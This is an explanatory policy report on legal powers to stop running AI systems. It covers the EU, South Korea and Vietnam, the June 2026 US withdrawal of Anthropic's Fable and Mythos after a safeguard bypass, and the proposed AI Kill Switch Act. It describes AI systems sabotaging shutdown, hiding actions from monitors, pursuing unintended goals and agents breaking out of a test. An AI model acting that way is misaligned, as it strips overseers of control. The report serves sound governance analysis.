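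## Legal powers to order a stop

Few public authorities have a clear legal power to issue a stop order, a binding instruction to halt or restrict an AI system. Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and AI companies' own policies, and found that only seven contain a binding stop requirement. He counts three kinds of requirement: a public authority's power to order a halt, a company's duty to carry one out, and a duty to build in the ability to halt.

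The proportion depends partly on how Perez counts. Thirteen of the forty entries are similar laws on companion chatbots, which twelve US states passed within eighteen months, and none of them requires a stop. Counting them as one entry would make the proportion seven out of 28. Perez also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, so he doesn't include Texas's power to suspend a driverless car's authorisation.

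Some of the seven have little to do with dangerous agents. California's AI Transparency Act gives an AI company 96 hours to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. China's two sets of rules mainly control information and let regulators suspend a service if, for example, its provider refuses to correct a problem. Only three of the seven provide a way to stop a system that is already running: the EU's AI Act, one of South Korea's two laws, and Vietnam's.

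### The EU, South Korea and Vietnam

| Provision | Who may act | Trigger | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People the deployer appoints to oversee a high-risk system | Their own judgement | No public authority may use the stop button |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer | Reason to think the system may be a risk even when used as instructed | Other customers' use continues |
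| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | The Commission considers it necessary | The servers and tools that an agent uses |
| South Korea, informatisation law | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | Any duty to install a shutdown function |
| Vietnam, AI law | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident | In most cases, danger before an incident |

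Article 14 requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants. Once these rules apply, the workshop would need a stop button for an AI system that chose which joiner to hire, but probably not for the agent that buys its varnish. The provider must build the button, and the deployer decides who may press it.

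Article 26 requires a deployer that has reason to suspect a risk to stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger, because the deployer needs the system and also decides whether it is dangerous enough to stop. The deployer is poorly placed to judge, since it can't inspect the model and the provider writes the instructions for safe use.

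National regulators can order a recall, which the Act defines broadly enough to include disabling a system in use. They first give the company up to fifteen working days to correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules. Under Article 93, the Commission can require providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind most agents, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

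The AI Act can also make a company responsible for stopping a system that it has no ability to stop. If a software firm makes substantial changes to a high-risk system, the provider's duties pass to that firm. The AI company behind the model then stops being the system's provider, though it has to cooperate and might still be running the model. The Act requires each company to notify others of a problem, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

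South Korea's informatisation law has the opposite weakness. An agency head can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so a company that receives an order may not have one. Perez also doubts that a power spread across central government would work in an emergency, because no agency has the job of preparing to use it. The country's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister investigate a company and then order it to end a violation. The law also funds research into how emergency shutdown might work.

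Perez considers Vietnam's the most complete national law. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can order a suspension without waiting to see whether the company acts. For systems already running when the law took effect in March 2026, regulators can also act before any incident if there is a risk of serious harm. That power lasts only for a transition period of 12 months, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance.

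### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The United States has no law designed for stopping a running AI system, but in June 2026 its government used export controls to stop two of the world's most capable models within hours.

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited AI companies to give the government early access to their most advanced models. Participation was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any compulsory licensing. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Amazon researchers found and reported a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of the report.

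Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. A Commerce Department letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities, so it cut off everyone, and by about 10 p.m. Fable's users had lost access.

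The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted reluctantly. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks also said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

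Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic added that Fable had also written code to exploit one flaw, but that all eight other models it tested could do the same. If so, withdrawing Fable did little to hinder attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but outsiders with access to the Amazon report could check it.

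Accounts also differ on whether Amodei had been hard to reach. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports an official's claim that the company had said he was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

The legal argument relied on a different danger from the one that started the dispute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The regulation he invoked covers a defined set of countries, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, but his order covered foreign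 nationals from every country.

It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone using Fable sends and receives text, and never obtains the model's weights. The Harvard essay compares this to cloud computing, which the Commerce Department has treated as a service outside these rules, and calls the order's legal basis novel and uncertain. Rozenshtein finds that basis at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology, such as information needed to develop cyberattack tools. He acknowledges that this wouldn't necessarily justify blocking all foreign access. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law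 didn't cover it.

Members of Congress also asked, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), whether the department had bypassed a legal requirement for interagency review and public notice. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export law.

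The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, much sooner than most lawsuits reach a decision. The models returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos again because he was satisfied with the safeguards, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

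The government showed that it could quickly stop a model run by one company, since users lost access less than five hours after the letter. But it cut off every user to deal with one technique, and the eventual remedy was a filter.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would create a dedicated power to order a stop. Perez describes it as the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. The details below come from the text on Lieu's website, dated 13 July.

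The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, at US cloud prices. A company must comply if it offers such a system to others through a hosted service or similar connection, and it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The workshop would be far too small to have to comply, but the company that runs its agent's model might have to.

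Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would have to consider less drastic measures too, such as slowing the system down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version, and whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

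Four kinds of incident would allow the Secretary to order a stop, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence:

1. The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
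4. It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The response must be proportionate. Once the company receives the order, it must preserve the model's weights and activity data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Officials then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. The workshop's owner needs to take much the same steps when she stops her agent.

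A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and failing to answer counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. A request for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the Secretary had to decide whether to correct it.

A company that defies an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day. For the smallest company covered, with $500 million in annual revenue from the technology, the maximum fine for defiance would use up a year's revenue in 25 days. A company earning $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it might find the fine cheaper than the shutdown. The government could also go to court to force a company to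 comply, though that would take time.

### How the bill would apply to real cases

Only one of the four triggers requires any damage. The loss-of-control trigger is especially broad because it covers any unintended goal that a system pursues outside testing. If the workshop's agent began stockpiling varnish for no good reason, it could meet the literal definition. The bill's examples are much more serious, such as a system that subverts its monitoring or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. A court might interpret the general definition in light of those examples. Even if the stockpiling met the definition, a proportionate response would be to suspend one account at most.

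Perez criticises the bill for reacting to past incidents instead of imminent ones. That is true of the trigger for deaths and damage, but the other triggers, such as a system hiding its actions or tampering with its shutdown mechanism, would often let officials act before anyone is hurt.

The bill probably wouldn't have authorised the June order. A model that a user has tricked into finding software flaws hasn't resisted shutdown or hidden anything from its monitors, and nobody had shown that Fable caused serious damage. The government would have needed another legal basis or Anthropic's agreement.

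It is less clear whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack in July. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test when they broke out. The government could argue that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, happens in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Since the worst incident so far began in a test, Congress should make clear that the exemption ends when a system affects anyone outside the test. The bill may also not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, because it covers systems offered to other people.

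An article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office reports that the bill as written also wouldn't affect open-weight models, though they could later become part of an alert system. A company can't shut down copies on other people's machines, so a duty to do so would achieve little.

### SB 1047 and California's new plan

Two years earlier, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model, and every derivative they controlled. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would use this capability, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability in some circumstances. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

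SB 1047 went further than the AI Kill Switch Act by covering training and some of the computers. But it mainly required companies to be able to stop their systems, and didn't give an official the power to stop a running system.

Newsom has since begun advocating such a power. In September 2026 he issued an executive order on independent oversight and a kill switch, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) introduced the people who would help carry it out. His administration published its recommendations on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), the recommendations would let the state order an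 immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. They would also require independent testing during training, development and deployment.

Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) likewise describes the shutdown power as a recommendation. The legislature still has to create it, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. Because companies serve the whole country from shared systems, a shutdown order from California could affect users across the country. Companies would probably challenge the state's right to issue one.

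Feldgoise and colleagues list two other federal bills, S. 5417 in the Senate and a House bill from Representative Tom Kean, among the recent proposals to require kill switches. The table gives the status of the main American proposals.

| Proposal | Main provision on stopping | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Developers must be able to carry out a full shutdown | Vetoed in September 2024 |
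| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Homeland Security can order a stop after an incident | Introduced in July and sent to a House subcommittee |
| S. 5417 and the Kean bill | AI systems must have kill switches | Still proposals in mid-November |
| California's recommendations | The state can order an emergency shutdown | Published in November, with legislation promised from January |

Lieu will soon have more influence over whether his bill passes. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that he was the new chair of the House Democratic caucus and wanted the shutdown powers passed before the new Congress begins. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

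None of the American bills described above would let officials order an electricity company to cut a data centre's power. The British proposal on data-centre shutdown addresses this more directly, but Perez found that the UK had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

### Objections to a government stop power

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that current proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would order a stop, what it would shut off, and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, has a vague loss-of-control trigger. The vagueness lets officials respond to dangers nobody predicted, but it also makes it hard for a company to show that an order was improper.

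A government could use that discretion against a company it dislikes. The June order came while Anthropic was in court over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. This doesn't prove the motive was political, but the order would have been easier to defend if the government had published a standard beforehand and applied it to every company.

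Officials may also lack the knowledge to judge whether a model is dangerous. Perez observes that regulators are only beginning to build the capacity to evaluate models, and usually depend on the developer's account. The United States has some of this expertise at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the new filter. Anthropic says they found both versions extremely strong. A stop law could require officials to consult such a body before issuing an order or, if there is no time, within a day afterwards.

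Overbroad orders are a more practical worry, because the June case shows how easily one can happen. CEPA, a research organisation that works on European policy, argues that the withdrawal hurt people defending computers against cyberattacks and angered Europeans. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* asks who should be able to use such a switch and on what evidence, and argues that the order did nothing for safety. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of proportionate remedies and of a standard process for assessing risks. Under a better process, officials might have asked Anthropic to block one kind of request while experts examined the evidence.

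The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes compulsory kill switches altogether. One serious danger is that an attacker could impersonate the authority that orders stops. Perez therefore proposes that companies verify both who sent an order and whether that person may require the action. Like the stop itself, this check has to work independently of the agent.

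### Why companies can't be the only judges

If no public authority can order a stop, the decision is usually left to the developer, which knows the system best but also has the most to lose from switching it off. As the earlier example of a $2 million stop showed, a company that would suffer only part of the harm has reason to wait for stronger evidence than the public would want.

Companies' own policies offer little protection once a model is running. Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delaying development or withholding a release, but don't commit the companies to maintaining a way to interrupt a deployed model. Anthropic also acknowledges in its policy that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and might be good at hiding evidence. It therefore demands very high standards of evidence, but Perez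 reasonably objects that these don't help much if the system being assessed can manipulate the evidence.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law lets the authority that receives the alert stop the model. An official who learned that a model was helping to attack a hospital would have to ask the company to stop it or find another law that applied.

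Requiring a court order first would put the decision before an independent judge, but it could take too long, as could cutting off a data centre's power. In an emergency, it makes more sense to let an official order the stop and have a court review the decision soon afterwards.

In its statement on the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had called for such a power in an essay that month, along with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to limit the power.

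### Limits on a stop order

Perez proposes several limits, most of which the AI Kill Switch Act lacks or only partly includes.

| Question | AI Kill Switch Act | Perez's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| When can officials act? | After a defined incident | When needed to prevent serious, imminent harm |
| Who receives the order? | The company that offers the AI system | Also cloud companies, model hosts and gateways between agents and tools |
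| Must officials give reasons? | In a report to Congress, with no deadline | In the order itself |
| When does the order expire? | No time limit | After a short period, unless officials show a fresh need |
| Can the company challenge it? | Yes, but reconsideration doesn't suspend the order | Yes, with prompt review |
| When can the system restart? | No conditions | When it meets conditions stated in the order |

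An expiry date on a stop order requires the government to justify each extension. Suppose officials order a cloud company to suspend three accounts for 72 hours because an agent using them has broken into a hospital's records. To extend the suspension, they have to produce new evidence by the third day. Without an expiry date, the customer would have to persuade somebody to lift an order that might have been a mistake. However, an order could lapse while the agent was still dangerous, so officials would need a quick way to renew it.

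The reasons for an order should identify the activity that has to stop. If the order is to end the attack on the hospital, the cloud company can choose which accounts to suspend. Shutting down the whole service would also cut off the workshop's varnish supply. A court can also test a written reason. In June, Anthropic had to infer the government's technical concern because the government didn't explain it in the letter.

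A stop order to several companies will work only if they have prepared for it together. Perez wants an interruption plan, agreed before deployment, that binds every company needed to carry out a stop. The AI Act requires some of these companies to agree in writing on how they will help the provider comply with the law, but it doesn't cover their duties to each other during a stop.

Officials also need evidence from outside the company's management. Perez recommends giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the developer's findings, so they can test them. Employees are another source, and California and Connecticut already forbid large AI developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

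Setting conditions for a restart in the stop order would help both the government and the company. Anthropic got its models back after it fixed the reported problem to the government's satisfaction, but the two sides had to work out what was enough while customers waited. An order could instead state from the outset that access will return once a named body confirms that the fix blocks the dangerous behaviour. For the hospital attack, the conditions might be that the cloud company has revoked the stolen credentials, preserved the logs and found no other accounts running the same agent.
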